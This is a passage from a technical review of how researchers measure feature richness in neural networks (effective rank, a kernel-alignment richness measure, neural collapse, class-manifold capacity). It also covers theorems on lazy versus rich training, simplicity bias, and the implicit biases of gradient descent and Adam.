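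A higher count is not always better. Ipsen and Saibaba describe a theoretical bound on a network's error on new data, and this bound falls as the stable ranks of the network's weight matrices fall. The stable rank of a weight matrix also sets a lower limit on how strongly random noise in a layer's input affects its output. In recommender systems, by contrast, a higher stable rank of the learned user and item vectors is associated with better performance.

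### Effects of the mean, noise and sample size

A component that is the same for every input cannot help distinguish inputs, but it can dominate the spectrum. Nam and colleagues found that the strongest direction in the last hidden layer was almost constant across inputs in all but one of their experiments, and they leave it out when they describe the spectrum. Ruan and colleagues do not subtract the mean of the hidden states in their formula. If a constant component has a mean square of 90 and ten other directions have a variance of 1 each, the effective rank from squares is 1.7 before subtracting the mean and 10 after. A constant component may partly explain some of the very low values that Ruan and colleagues report, such as an average of 1.86 for a vision transformer trained with Adam.

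Noise has the opposite effect. If a layer has two useful directions with variance 1 and 500 noisy ones with variance 0.01, the participation ratio is 24 and the effective rank from squares is 188. Without the noise, both would be 2. Many weak directions raise the entropy-based counts more because these counts give weak directions more weight than the participation ratio does.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes how this kind of error could bias a comparison between networks. Its dimensionality measure uses the average hidden state of each word or word fragment over a limited number of contexts. The error in these averages adds roughly equal variance to every direction. The variation behind this error differed by a factor of 700 between training runs and tends to be larger in better models, so better models could appear to use more directions because their averages are noisier. To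 correct for this, the researchers split the contexts into two halves and use only what the halves have in common.

Small samples lower the count. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the participation ratio, under the assumption that the inputs and the neurons each have activations of uniform overall size:

1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true

P is the number of inputs and Q is the number of recorded neurons. The 1/Q term matters mostly in neuroscience, where researchers record only some of the neurons. It drops out if the question is about one particular layer and all its units are known. In that case, with 50 inputs, a layer with a true value of 100 measures about 33 and one with a true value of 20 measures about 14, so a fivefold difference shrinks to a little over twofold. Chun and colleagues give a corrected estimator, and a version that also removes noise if two independent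 measurements of the same inputs are available.

### A richness measure for the last hidden layer

Nam and colleagues use the activations to measure whether training was rich or lazy. They reason that rich training tends to strengthen only the directions needed to produce the output, so they compare the last hidden layer with the network's output.

For a set of inputs, let K be the *feature kernel*, a matrix whose entries are the inner products between the hidden activations of each pair of inputs. Let P be the projection onto the patterns across inputs that weighted sums of the network's outputs can produce. After removing the constant component from both, the measure is

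D = 1 − Tr(KP) / (‖K‖ ‖P‖)

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and ‖·‖ is the root of the summed squares of all entries. The fraction is a standard similarity score, centred kernel alignment, which lies between 0 and 1. A value of D = 0 means that the features span exactly what the output needs, with equal strength in each direction, and Nam and colleagues treat it as the richest possible outcome.

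With ten classes, the outputs of a network that fits the data perfectly span nine directions after the constant is removed. If the hidden layer uses these nine equally and no others, D is 0. If it uses 36 directions equally, including the nine, D is 1 − √(9/36) = 0.5. D also depends on which directions the layer uses. If nearly all the variance lies in one direction that does not affect the output, D is close to 1 even though the effective rank is also close to 1.

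This measure has a close link to *neural collapse*, a pattern that Papyan and colleagues (2020) described in classifiers trained beyond the point where they make no errors on the training set. Neural collapse has four parts:

- The hidden activations of all training images in a class converge to a single point, the class mean.
- The class means become equally far from each other and from their common centre.
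- The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean.

Nam and colleagues proved that D = 0 implies the first two if the classes have equal size and the network outputs exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In that case, the inner product between two images' activations is a + b if the images belong to the same class and a if they do not. The squared distance between the activations of two images of the same class is then (a + b) + (a + b) − 2(a + b) = 0, so they share a single point. For any two images of different classes, it is 2(a + b) − 2a = 2b, so all the class points are equally far apart.

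### Tests of the richness measure

Nam and colleagues compared their measure with three others: the similarity between feature kernels before and after training, the size of the weights, and the variation within classes relative to variation between them. A lower value on any of the four is supposed to mean richer training.

In one test, a network was trained on MNIST with strong weight decay and a negligible learning rate, so its weights shrank but it learned nothing. Its accuracy stayed at about 10%, which is chance level. In the other test, the training targets were divided by a factor α. Earlier work had established that a larger α makes training lazier, so a good measure should rise with α.

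| Measure | Before decay | After decay | α = 0.2 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.59 | 1.0 | 0.049 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Similarity to the initial kernel | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.068 | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| Squared size of the weights | 3,100 | 0.000022 | 3,400 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Variation within classes relative to between | 120,000 | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 23,000 | 3,200 | 810 |

Only D behaved as expected in both tests. The other three fell sharply when the weights shrank, as they would if training had been rich. Similarity to the initial kernel showed no clear trend with α, and the class measure fell as training became lazier.

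The comparison with the class measure is less informative than the other two. To avoid dividing by almost zero, Nam and colleagues added 0.0001 to the variation between classes in every direction. Most of their results for this measure are close to the variation within classes divided by 0.0001. After the weight decay, for example, the variation within classes was 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁸, which gives 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁴. So the measure mostly tracked how large the activations were, and a version without the added constant might have done better.

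D also changed as expected in a case of *grokking*, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training set. Researchers generally interpret grokking as a switch from lazy to rich training. A small transformer learning division modulo 97 reached 100% training accuracy by step 200. By step 3,000, its test accuracy had risen from 5.2% to 99.8% and D had fallen from 0.51 to 0.11.

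### Why the richest networks have the lowest rank

A network that is as rich as possible by this measure has few active directions. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached D = 0.003, and its last hidden layer, which has 512 units, had an effective dimension of 10.4. On CIFAR-100, the effective dimension was 99.9. Nam and colleagues compute this dimension like the effective rank from squares, and it includes one direction for the constant. Ruan and colleagues, however, use a high effective rank as a measure of "feature richness". A hidden layer that is very rich by D could therefore count as very poor by effective rank.

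The effective dimension in these networks depends more on the form of the output than on how many properties of the image the network has learned to detect. Nam and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST to output the digit as one number instead of ten class scores. With the same images, this network used two directions instead of ten, and one of the two was constant.

A network can also have a low D without learning useful features. When Nam and colleagues shuffled all the CIFAR-10 labels, so that the network could only memorise the training images, D was 0.034 and test accuracy was 9.5%. With the true labels, D was 0.031 and test accuracy was 95.0%.

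Neural collapse can also hide which features a network relies on. When both halves of the Dominoes images determine the label, one network could recognise only the digit and another only the vehicle. If both networks collapse, each has one point per class, and their spectra on the training images have the same shape. A swap or a conflict test would distinguish them.

These results concern the last hidden layer, where networks tend most strongly to use few directions. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, earlier layers used many directions that were only weakly related to the output, and the number fell with depth. A network with a collapsed last layer may therefore still have diverse features in earlier layers. Nam and colleagues' measure also assumes classes of equal size, and they leave extending it to unequal classes for future work.

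### Decoding specific features

Decoded accuracy instead measures whether a particular known feature is present in the hidden layer. Vasudeva and colleagues used it on a version of Dominoes in which the photograph always matches the label but the digit matches it only 95% of the time. They trained a network with SGD, and its worst-group accuracy was 0.8% on ordinary test images and 1.7% when they replaced the digit with black. When they instead retrained the last layer on data with equal numbers of each combination of digit and photograph, it rose to 71.0%. The test without digits suggests that the network had learned almost nothing about the photographs, but the hidden layer contained enough information to classify most of them.

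*Decoded correlation* does the same for features defined by a formula. Vasudeva and colleagues used a dataset from Qiu and colleagues (2024) whose inputs are lists of 50 values, each 1 or −1. The core feature is a complicated function of eight of these values and always matches the label. The spurious feature is a single value that usually matches it. After training the network, they retrained its last layer separately to predict each feature, then averaged the product of the prediction and the true value over random inputs. A perfect decoder scores 1 and guessing scores 0, so a score of c corresponds to an accuracy of (1 + c)/2.

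The decoded core correlation was 0.51 for SGD and 0.87 for Adam (accuracies of about 76% and 94%). The decoded spurious correlation was 0.78 for SGD and 0.36 for Adam. Because the Adam network contained more of the core feature and less of the spurious one, the result is clearer evidence of a better choice of features than of a larger number of them, though Vasudeva and colleagues describe it as richer feature learning by Adam.

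Decoding and rank can give different results because a retrained last layer can amplify weak directions. If a hidden layer contains two independent features of equal size but scales the second down by a factor of 100, its effective rank is 1.06, yet without noise a new last layer can recover both features perfectly. Ipsen and Saibaba show that multiplying a matrix by an invertible one, which loses no information, can change its stable rank from the minimum to the maximum. Conversely, a layer of pure noise can have a very high rank but cont                    nothing to decode.

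Decoding requires labels for the feature, and it detects only what a weighted sum of the activations can express. A feature can also be decodable even if the hidden layers were never trained. Nam and colleagues trained only the last layer of a convolutional network on MNIST, leaving the earlier layers at their random starting values, and it reached 96.8% test accuracy, compared with 99.1% with full training. High decoding accuracy for an easy feature is therefore weak evidence that the hidden layers learned it, unless decoding from an untrained network is clearly less accurate.

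### The geometry of classes

Chou and colleagues treat the hidden activations for all images of a class as a cloud of points, which they call a manifold. Its *capacity* measures how easily a flat boundary can separate these clouds. To estimate it, one projects the clouds onto random subspaces of fewer and fewer dimensions, randomly divides the classes into two groups, and checks whether a linear classifier can still separate the groups. Capacity is high when the clouds remain separable in few dimensions relative to the number of classes.

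Two properties of the clouds largely determine it. The *radius* R is the spread of a cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and the *dimension* D (not Nam and colleagues' D) is roughly the number of directions in which it spreads:

capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

With R = 1 and D = 10, capacity is 0.2. Either halving the radius or reducing the dimension from 10 to 4 raises it to 0.5. Networks can therefore make their classes equally separable in different ways. Other measures describe the alignment between the centres of different clouds, between the directions in which the clouds spread, and between the centres and those directions.

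Dimension here refers to variation within a class, whereas the effective rank of a whole layer also includes differences between classes. Neural collapse shrinks each class's cloud of activations to a point but keeps the classes separate, so capacity becomes very high while the layer still uses about as many directions as there are classes.

Chou and colleagues tested capacity on two-layer networks that classified random clouds of points, using a scale factor to make training richer or lazier. Capacity distinguished richer from lazier training better than accuracy, weight change, or the alignment of the activations or the kernel with the labels. It also identified which networks had better features before training, while the alignment between activations and labels ranked them in the wrong order. For a simplified two-layer network, they proved that capacity after one step of gradient descent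 rises with the learning rate, and that accuracy rises with capacity. This supports capacity as a measure of useful feature learning, but it also means that capacity lacks the independence from performance that was the main aim of Nam and colleagues' measure.

The separate geometric measures can reveal differences that do not show up in capacity. Chou and colleagues trained recurrent networks on tasks from neuroscience, starting from weight matrices of different rank. All reached about the same capacity, but those that started with low-rank weights had clouds with a larger radius and a smaller dimension. The meaning of such differences is less clear. When Chou and colleagues made training on CIFAR-10 extremely rich, the hidden layer became much less useful for classifying CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 clouds had grown in radius in a VGG-11, an older type of image classifier, but in dimension in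 a ResNet-18.

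## Proofs about initialisation and width

Chou et al. and Nam et al. made training richer or lazier by changing a single scale factor. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) explained why this works for almost any model. For example, a model with one weight w and output α(w² − 1) starts with an output of 0 if w starts at 1. If the target is 1 and α = 100, w only has to rise to about 1.005. The slope of the output with respect to w hardly changes, so training would go almost the same if the straight line 200(w − 1) replaced the model. If α = 0.1, w has to rise to about 3.3, and the slope more than triples.

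For a neural network, the straight-line version is

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ is the vector of all weights, θ₀ is their starting values, and ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. The model is linear in the weights, though it can be a complicated function of the input x. The entries of ∇f(x; θ₀) are fixed features, and training changes only their coefficients. The inner product of the gradients at two inputs, ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀), is the *neural tangent kernel*. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for the other. In the lazy regime the kernel stays nearly constant, so the network's architecture and starting weights determine before training which functions are easy to learn.

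Larger starting weights have much the same effect as a larger α. Most of the proofs below concern ReLU networks, whose hidden units output the positive part of a weighted sum. Doubling every weight in a three-layer ReLU network without bias terms multiplies its output by eight, and Chizat and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to raising α eightfold. Such networks therefore become lazy as the starting weights grow, provided the starting output stays small, for example because the units' contributions cancel out.

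### Two limits of a wide network

Width matters through the same mechanism. A network with one hidden layer of m units computes

f(x) = s Σ aⱼ φ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

where φ takes the positive part and s is a scale that may depend on m. To change the output by 1, each of the m terms has to change by about 1/(ms) if they all change in the same direction. With s = 1/√m and m = 10,000, that is a change of 0.01 per unit, and it shrinks further as the network widens. With s = 1/m, it is always 1. Chizat and colleagues proved that training becomes lazy whenever ms grows without limit as m increases, and that s = 1/m is the critical scale at which the units keep moving.

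Width alone therefore does not determine whether a network is lazy or rich. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, illustrate this with a network of 200 hidden units trained to imitate a network with three. They set s to α/200. With α = 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three units. With α = 30, the loss still fell but the weights hardly moved. At this width, the 1/√m scaling corresponds to an α of about 14.

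The 1/m scaling first appeared in theories of networks with one hidden layer. Simon and colleagues credit Geiger and colleagues (2020) and Yang and Hu (2021) with extending it to networks of any depth. The resulting rules, called the Maximal Update Parameterization, adjust the scale of each layer to the width so that hidden features change by a similar amount in wider networks. Without this adjustment, training may be lazier in a wide network than in a narrow one, which would confound a comparison of their widths.

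### The maximum-margin limit

At the 1/m scale, an infinitely wide network is a probability distribution over hidden units, and its output is the average of aφ(w · x + b) over that distribution. Training changes the distribution, and theorists study how it behaves as training time goes to infinity to find out which features the network ends up with.

With labels y of +1 and −1, the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−yf(x))) never reaches zero. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss further, so the weights grow forever and only their relative sizes can settle. The examples with the smallest yf(x) soon account for most of the loss, since an example with yf(x) = 5 contributes about 150 times as much as one with yf(x) = 10. Training therefore mostly raises the smallest value of yf(x), which is called the *margin*.

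Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, proved that if the relative sizes settle, the limit has the largest possible margin among all distributions of units whose weights (w, b, a) have a total length of 1. The result is strong because gradient methods can get stuck at solutions that are only locally optimal. Earlier work on finite-width networks had guaranteed only a critical point of the margin problem.

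The proof requires starting weights that cover every direction, and it replaces gradient descent with gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps on the whole training set. The main version assumes a smooth activation function, and a separate theorem covers ReLU. The largest gap is that the result assumes the gradient flow converges, which Chizat and Bach describe as an open question. They also do not say how wide the network must be or how long training must last. Their method can bound the difference between a finite-width network and the infinite-width one, but the bound grows exponentially with training time.

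Chizat and Bach show that a preference for large margins can help when the label depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input. The achievable margin does not shrink as irrelevant dimensions are added, and the network needs fewer examples to generalise. A network that trains only its last layer has no such guarantee. The network ignores only noise in this setting, but the next theorem concerns data in which the ignored coordinates are informative.

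### The independent features theorem

Morwani and colleagues apply the maximum-margin limit to inputs whose coordinates are statistically independent once the label is known, which they call the *independent features model*. They make three main assumptions about the coordinates:

- The first coordinate, x₁, separates the labels with a single threshold. It is at least γ for label +1 and at most −γ for label −1, and both of these boundary values occur.
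- No other coordinate does so. Each can be 0 for label −1 and can be either −1 or +1 for label +1, so negative examples lie between positive ones.
- At least one of these other coordinates still determines the label completely, because its values for the two labels never overlap.

They also require γ to be at least 1, and take over the conditions of the maximum-margin limit, including convergence. Under these assumptions, every hidden unit ends up in one of two directions, with half of the units in each. Both directions involve only x₁ and the bias. For γ = 1, the infinitely wide network computes

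f(x) = 0.177 [φ(x₁ + 1) − φ(1 − x₁)]

apart from its overall size. There may be a thousand other coordinates that each determine the label, and the network uses none of them. The same holds if the data are rotated, so the features need not line up with the input coordinates.

The proof shows why the margin favours x₁. For γ = 1, the hardest examples are one negative example with x₁ = −1 and zeros elsewhere, and positive examples with x₁ = 1 and every combination of −1 and +1 elsewhere. The negative example gets half of the total weight, and the positive examples share the other half equally. A network's margin cannot exceed its weighted average of yf(x) over these examples. That average is also an average over the hidden units, so no network can have a larger margin than the score of the best single unit.

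The weights of each unit have a limited total length. A unit that has input weights only on x₁ and the bias scores at most 0.354. If a unit ignores x₁ and uses the other coordinates, then for every positive example that raises its input, another lowers it by the same amount, and the negative example leaves it unchanged. Such a unit scores at most 0.125, however many coordinates it combines. Units that mix x₁ with other coordinates also score less than 0.354. Only two directions reach this value, one active mainly for positive examples and the other for negative examples, and a network made of equal parts of both has a margin of 0.354.

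The result depends on the size of the features as well as their simplicity. If x₂ were −20 or +20 for positive examples instead of −1 or +1, a network that used x₂ alone could reach a margin of 0.417, which is more than x₁ alone allows. The theorem excludes this case by requiring the values −1 and +1 to occur. It therefore shows that the network relies on a linear feature when that feature is strong enough, but doesn't show that it always relies on the simplest feature.

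The theorem also requires a simple feature that always predicts the label correctly. In the Waterbirds training set, the background gives the wrong label for 5% of the images, so a network that used only the background would have a negative margin. The theorem fits Dominoes images better, because each half can fully determine the label.

In this limit, the loss of diversity affects the representation as well as the output. All hidden units depend on x₁ alone, so retraining the last layer could not recover the other coordinates. Training a second network on data with x₁ removed would recover them, and Morwani and colleagues prove that the two networks rely on entirely different coordinates.

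### Simplicity bias in the lazy regime

Morwani and colleagues prove, for a much narrower case, that the bias also occurs in lazy training, so it does not come only from hidden units moving towards x₁. Their dataset consists of the hard examples just described, with x₁ equal to γ times the label, and they study the maximum-margin classifier for the neural tangent kernel, which is the solution that lazy training approaches on separable data. They show that, for γ between 7 and a small multiple of √d, where d is the number of coordinates, replacing all coordinates except x₁ with those of another example never changes the predicted label.

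They also show that when x₁ alone changes, the prediction is positive once x₁ reaches 0.73 and negative once it falls to −0.95γ, whatever the original label. This is surprising because the other coordinates together separate the classes by much more than x₁ does. In a million dimensions with γ = 7, the classes are 14 apart along x₁ and about 1,000 apart in the remaining coordinates.

The lazy theorem applies only above an unspecified number of dimensions, and it concerns predicted labels, not scores, so the other coordinates could still affect the network's confidence. The hidden units stay close to their random starting directions, so the representation keeps information about these coordinates even though the predicted labels do not depend on them. By contrast, in the experiment by Nam and colleagues with labels written into the pixels, the network with fixed hidden features used the whole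 image. Lazy training can therefore lead to broader use of the input, depending on the data.

### Sequential learning from small starting weights

The margin results describe the end of training, but small starting weights can also affect the order in which a network learns its features. The clearest proof of this is for linear networks, which have no activation functions. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by one matrix and then another, so it can represent only linear functions. Its training is still non-linear because each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights.

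Saxe and colleagues (2014) showed that training can split into independent parts, called modes. Each mode links one direction in the input to one direction in the output, and its strength λ is a singular value of the covariance between inputs and outputs. Let u and v be the weights of the two layers for one mode, so that the network's overall weight for it is θ = uv. Gradient flow changes u at the rate v(λ − θ) and v at the rate u(λ − θ). If u and v start equal, they stay equal, and θ changes at the rate 2θ(λ − θ). Changing the unit of time removes the factor of 2:

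dθ/dt = θ(λ − θ)

A mode with a small θ grows slowly at first, because each layer passes on little of the other's gradient. It then grows almost exponentially at rate λ, and levels off as θ approaches λ. As *From Parallel to Sequential* sets out, the solution is

θ(t) = λ / (1 + (λ/θ₀ − 1) exp(−λt))

where θ₀ is the starting value. The mode is half learned at time ln(λ/θ₀ − 1)/λ.

| Starting value θ₀ | Half-learned time, λ = 4 | Half-learned time, λ = 1 | Ratio |
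|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 2.1 | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.000001 | 3.8 | 13.8 | 3.6 |

When the modes start at 0.001, the strong mode is 99% learned at time 3.2, while the weak one has reached 2.5% of its final value. The effective rank of the product of the two matrices is 1.04 at that time and rises to 1.65 by the end of training. A one-layer network would learn both modes in parallel, because each would follow dθ/dt = λ − θ and be half learned at about time 0.7. Training the two-layer network with spectral descent also removes the strong mode's head start.

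More layers increase the delay. With L layers, the rate becomes Lθ^(2−2/L)(λ − θ), which is even smaller when θ is close to zero. If θ starts at 0.001, a two-layer network takes 3.3 times as long to half-learn the weak mode as the strong one, and a three-layer network takes 3.9 times as long. According to Simon and colleagues, small-batch noise and weight decay also strengthen the tendency to learn strong modes first.

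These formulas assume that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, that the starting weights line up with the modes, and that the layers start balanced. Under these assumptions, the linear network learns the weak mode late but does eventually learn it, because the loss cannot reach its minimum otherwise. Sequential learning leaves a feature out only if training stops early, or if the features learned first reduce the loss so much that little gradient remains for the others. The second case requires redundant features, and the modes in this model are independent.

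### Data without a linear boundary

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, extended the theory to non-linear networks and general datasets. They study networks with a finite number of hidden units, very small starting weights and a slightly smoothed ReLU. At first, the output is so close to zero that every training example has nearly the same influence on the weights. The hidden units therefore hardly affect one another, and each one's growth depends on

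G(v) = (1/2n) Σ yᵢ φ(v · xᵢ)

where v is the unit's input weights and n is the number of training examples. A unit pointing in direction v grows exponentially at rate |G(v)|, while also turning towards directions in which |G| is larger.

Small differences in growth rate lead to large differences in size over time. In the time a unit with a rate of 0.25 grows by a factor of 10,000, one with a rate of 0.20 grows by a factor of about 1,600, and the gap is wider when the starting weights are smaller. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that some units end up clustered around the directions where |G| is largest, and that the rest stay negligible. These directions depend on the data, not on the number of hidden units. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the clusters remain in place until the weights are no longer small, so a wide network behaves like one with a single unit per cluster.

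Width affects only whether the network finds all of these directions. One of their datasets has two groups of positive examples, around (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and two groups of negative examples, around (0, 1) and (0, −1). All examples are close to zero in the remaining coordinates. No linear boundary separates the labels, and |G| is largest in the directions of the four groups. If the groups are very tight and the network has m hidden units, the probability that every direction has at least one unit starting in a suitable position is at least about (1 − 0.75ᵐ)⁴. This bound is 79% for 10 units and 99% for 20, so adding more units soon produces mostly copies of existing ones.

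They also show that, for this dataset, the network keeps only these four directions if training continues forever, assuming that a network with just four units stays aligned with the groups. They tested this assumption in simulations, and also found that almost all of a network's 4,096 hidden units ended up in the four directions. However, the setup doesn't require the additional coordinates to contain information about the label, so the theorem shows that the network uses few directions but, unlike the independent features theorem, does not show that it ignores something useful.

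### Effective width and active neurons

The margin results concern classification. For regression, where the target is a number, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) proved in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* that infinitely many hidden units can collapse onto a finite number of directions. They use the 1/m scaling, weight decay and SGD with added random noise, and let the noise shrink to zero after training has converged. They call this *effective width collapse* because a network with one unit per direction computes the same function.

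In their theorem, the number of directions is at most 2P − 1, where P is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups, including the case where all inputs are on one side. The result holds for any positive weight decay and almost any starting distribution, because the noise eventually erases the influence of the starting weights. In the theorems above, by contrast, sequential learning and clustering require very small starting weights.

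The bound is loose. It is 7 for three training points in a plane and 9,901 for a hundred in general position, and it keeps growing with the training set. In an experiment with 1,000 hidden units and two input dimensions, Liang and colleagues found that the weights aligned along only a few directions. They also prove that each direction produces a different pattern of active, inactive and borderline responses to the training inputs.

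As with the rank of a hidden layer, a large effective width does not imply many features. For a hundred training points, the theorem allows up to 199 directions even if the input is a single number. The theorem also assumes that the trained network approaches a limit as the noise vanishes, which remains unproven even for one-dimensional inputs.

The number of active units can also change when the features do not. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) studies *mirror flow*, a generalisation of gradient flow in which how fast a weight changes depends on its current size. In one version, a weight of 1 changes about 100 times as fast as a weight of 0.01 with the same gradient, so the gap between large and small weights tends to widen. In another, larger weights change more slowly, which evens out their sizes.

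Jacobs and Montúfar show that for networks with one hidden layer, the maximum-margin problem amounts to minimising Σ|cⱼ|^(α/2), where cⱼ is the overall strength of unit j and α now depends on the version of mirror flow. If one unit has strength 1, the sum is 1 for every α. If four identical units split that strength equally, the sum is 2 for α = 1, 1 for α = 2 (ordinary gradient flow) and 0.5 for α = 3. The version with α = 1 therefore favours few active units and the one with α = 3 favours many, which Jacobs and Montúfar call sparse and dense feature learning.

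Both the sparse and dense versions are in the rich regime, since their hidden weights move far from their starting values. But the dense version's features are not necessarily more diverse. In one experiment, networks with 100 hidden units learned to imitate a network with three. The sparse version used a few units that pointed in the directions of the original three. The dense version had many more active units, but they lined up with the same three directions.

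### Deeper networks and finite training times

The independent features theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer because it depends on knowing where training ends, and Morwani and colleagues note that no comparably clear description of the end point exists for deeper networks. The margin results of Jacobs and Montúfar apply to ReLU networks of any depth and finite width, but they guarantee only that training approaches a point that meets the first-order conditions for maximising the margin. That point need not have the largest margin, and these results do not establish which features such a network uses.

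Real training runs may also end long before these limits matter. Under gradient flow, the size of the weights, raised to the power of the number of layers, grows only like the logarithm of training time. In a two-layer network, doubling the squared size of the weights therefore takes roughly the square of the time, such as a million units instead of a thousand. Some forms of mirror flow are much slower still. Jacobs and Montúfar show that the time needed to get close to the predicted solution can grow exponentially with the number of weights. In their simulations, such networks still resembled ones trained with ordinary gradient descent when training stopped.

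## Proofs comparing gradient descent with Adam

The most complete results concern linear classifiers, which predict the sign of w · x for a weight vector w. On separable data, where some w classifies every training example correctly, both methods lower the loss by making w longer, but the direction of w converges to a different limit under each. Gradient descent approaches the direction with the largest margin for a given Euclidean length of w. Zhang, Zou and Cao proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) that Adam instead approaches the direction with the largest margin for a given maximum norm, which is the largest absolute value among the weights.

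Suppose the training set consists of (3, 1) with label +1 and (−3, −1) with label −1. Both examples then have the same margin, 3w₁ + w₂. Among vectors of Euclidean length 1, the margin is largest when w points in the direction (3, 1). If instead no weight may exceed 1 in absolute value, it is largest at (1, 1). Gradient descent favours the first solution, so it weights the two features in proportion to their strength, while Adam favours the second and weights them equally. If both coordinates carried independent Gaussian noise of the same variance, (3, 1) would be the best weighting, so equal weights are not always better.

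Zhang and colleagues' theorem requires a learning rate that falls to zero slowly enough for its sum to be infinite, and gradients computed on the whole training set. The result can fail without the second condition. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, using one example per step, provably converges to the largest Euclidean margin instead.

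### The stability constant

An earlier result seems to contradict this. *The Implicit Regularization for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2020) covers networks in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. It analyses RMSprop and Adam without momentum, which both divide the gradient by a running average of its size. Both methods approached points that satisfy the first-order conditions for the largest Euclidean margin, as gradient descent does.

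The disagreement comes from the small constant ε that Adam adds to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Without averaging, the step for a weight with gradient g is g/(|g| + ε), and ε is usually 10⁻⁸. Gradients of 0.0003 and 0.0001 both give steps of almost exactly 1. But the gradients shrink towards zero as the loss does, and gradients of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰ give steps of 0.029 and 0.010, nearly the 3 to 1 ratio that gradient descent would give. Wang and colleagues keep ε in their analysis and let training run forever, so ε eventually becomes much larger than the gradients. Zhang and colleagues leave it out, arguing that people rarely train long enough to reach that stage.

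*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) calculates how long each stage lasts for linear classifiers. If the learning rate falls like 1/√t, the updates start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps that grows like the square of log(1/ε). At that point, the classifier still has nearly the largest possible margin in the maximum norm. Reaching a Euclidean margin larger than any such classifier has takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε. For ε = 10⁻⁸, the square of the logarithm is about 340, whereas 1/ε is 100 million. These growth rates have unknown constants, so they don't predict step counts, but they suggest that the maximum norm describes Adam better over ordinary training times.

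The second stage is slow because w is already long when the stage begins, with a length roughly proportional to log(1/ε). To change direction, w has to travel a distance comparable to that length, but the distance it travels during the stage grows only like the logarithm of the summed learning rates.

### Margins do not identify features

The known margin results are weaker for networks than for linear classifiers, because a network's weights also determine its features, whereas a linear classifier only weights fixed ones. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) showed that a family of methods including gradient descent and sign descent approach points that satisfy the first-order conditions for the largest margin, each in its own norm. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extended this to Adam without ε,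 assuming that the direction of the weights converges. The result covers smooth activation functions such as the squared ReLU, but the question remains open for the ordinary ReLU. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, with either activation function, gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, while Adam and sign descent with momentum reached larger margins in the maximum norm.

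Such a theorem may not determine which features a network uses. For example, suppose a network with four weights computes u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂ and is trained on (2, 1) with label +1 and (−2, −1) with label −1. A network that uses only x₁, with u₁ = v₁ and the other two weights at zero, satisfies the first-order conditions for the Euclidean margin, and so does one that uses only x₂, the weaker feature. Both also satisfy the conditions for the maximum norm, as does a network with four equal weights, which uses both features. To find out which of these solutions training reaches, one has to follow the weights during training.

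### Three Gaussian clusters

Vasudeva and colleagues did this for a two-layer ReLU network and data with two informative coordinates. Half of the examples are negative and form one cluster around (−μ₃, 0). The positive examples are split equally between clusters around (μ₁, μ) and (μ₁, −μ). All clusters have the same standard deviation σ. The distances μ₁ and μ₃ depend on a parameter ω:

μ₁ = (μ/2)(ω − 1/ω)

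μ₃ = (μ/2)(ω + 1/ω)

For ω = 2 and μ = 1, the centres are (−1.25, 0), (0.75, 1) and (0.75, −1). The first coordinate separates the labels fairly well by itself. The second helps only when combined with the first, because positive examples lie above and below the negative ones. When σ is small, the best boundary is close to the bent line ωx₁ + |x₂| = 0.

The network's output weights are fixed at +1 or −1, and only the input weights w of each hidden unit change. The loss is −y f(x), averaged over unlimited data. Gradient descent then moves a unit with output weight a in the direction

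a · E[y x · 1(w · x ≥ 0)]

where E is the average over the data and the last factor is 1 if the example activates the unit and 0 otherwise. For a = +1, positive examples pull w towards themselves and negative examples push it away. The negative cluster lies on the left, so all three clusters push the unit to the right. The two positive clusters pull in opposite vertical directions, and only the difference between them remains.

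The size of this difference determines which way the unit turns. Suppose ω = 2, μ = σ, and a unit points 45 degrees above the x₁ axis. The upper positive cluster activates it more often than the lower one does, so the pull is partly upwards, but its rightward part is about 3.0 times as large, and the pull points only 18 degrees above the axis. Once the unit has turned to 18 degrees, the ratio is 6.3 and the pull points 9 degrees above the axis, so the unit keeps turning towards x₁.

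Vasudeva and colleagues proved that if ω is at least 2 and μ/σ is at least 0.8, then under gradient flow every unit with a = +1 ends up along (1, 0) and every unit with a = −1 ends up along (−1, 0). The output then depends on x₁ alone, and the boundary is the straight line x₁ = 0. As in the independent features theorem, the hidden units also stop depending on the other coordinate.

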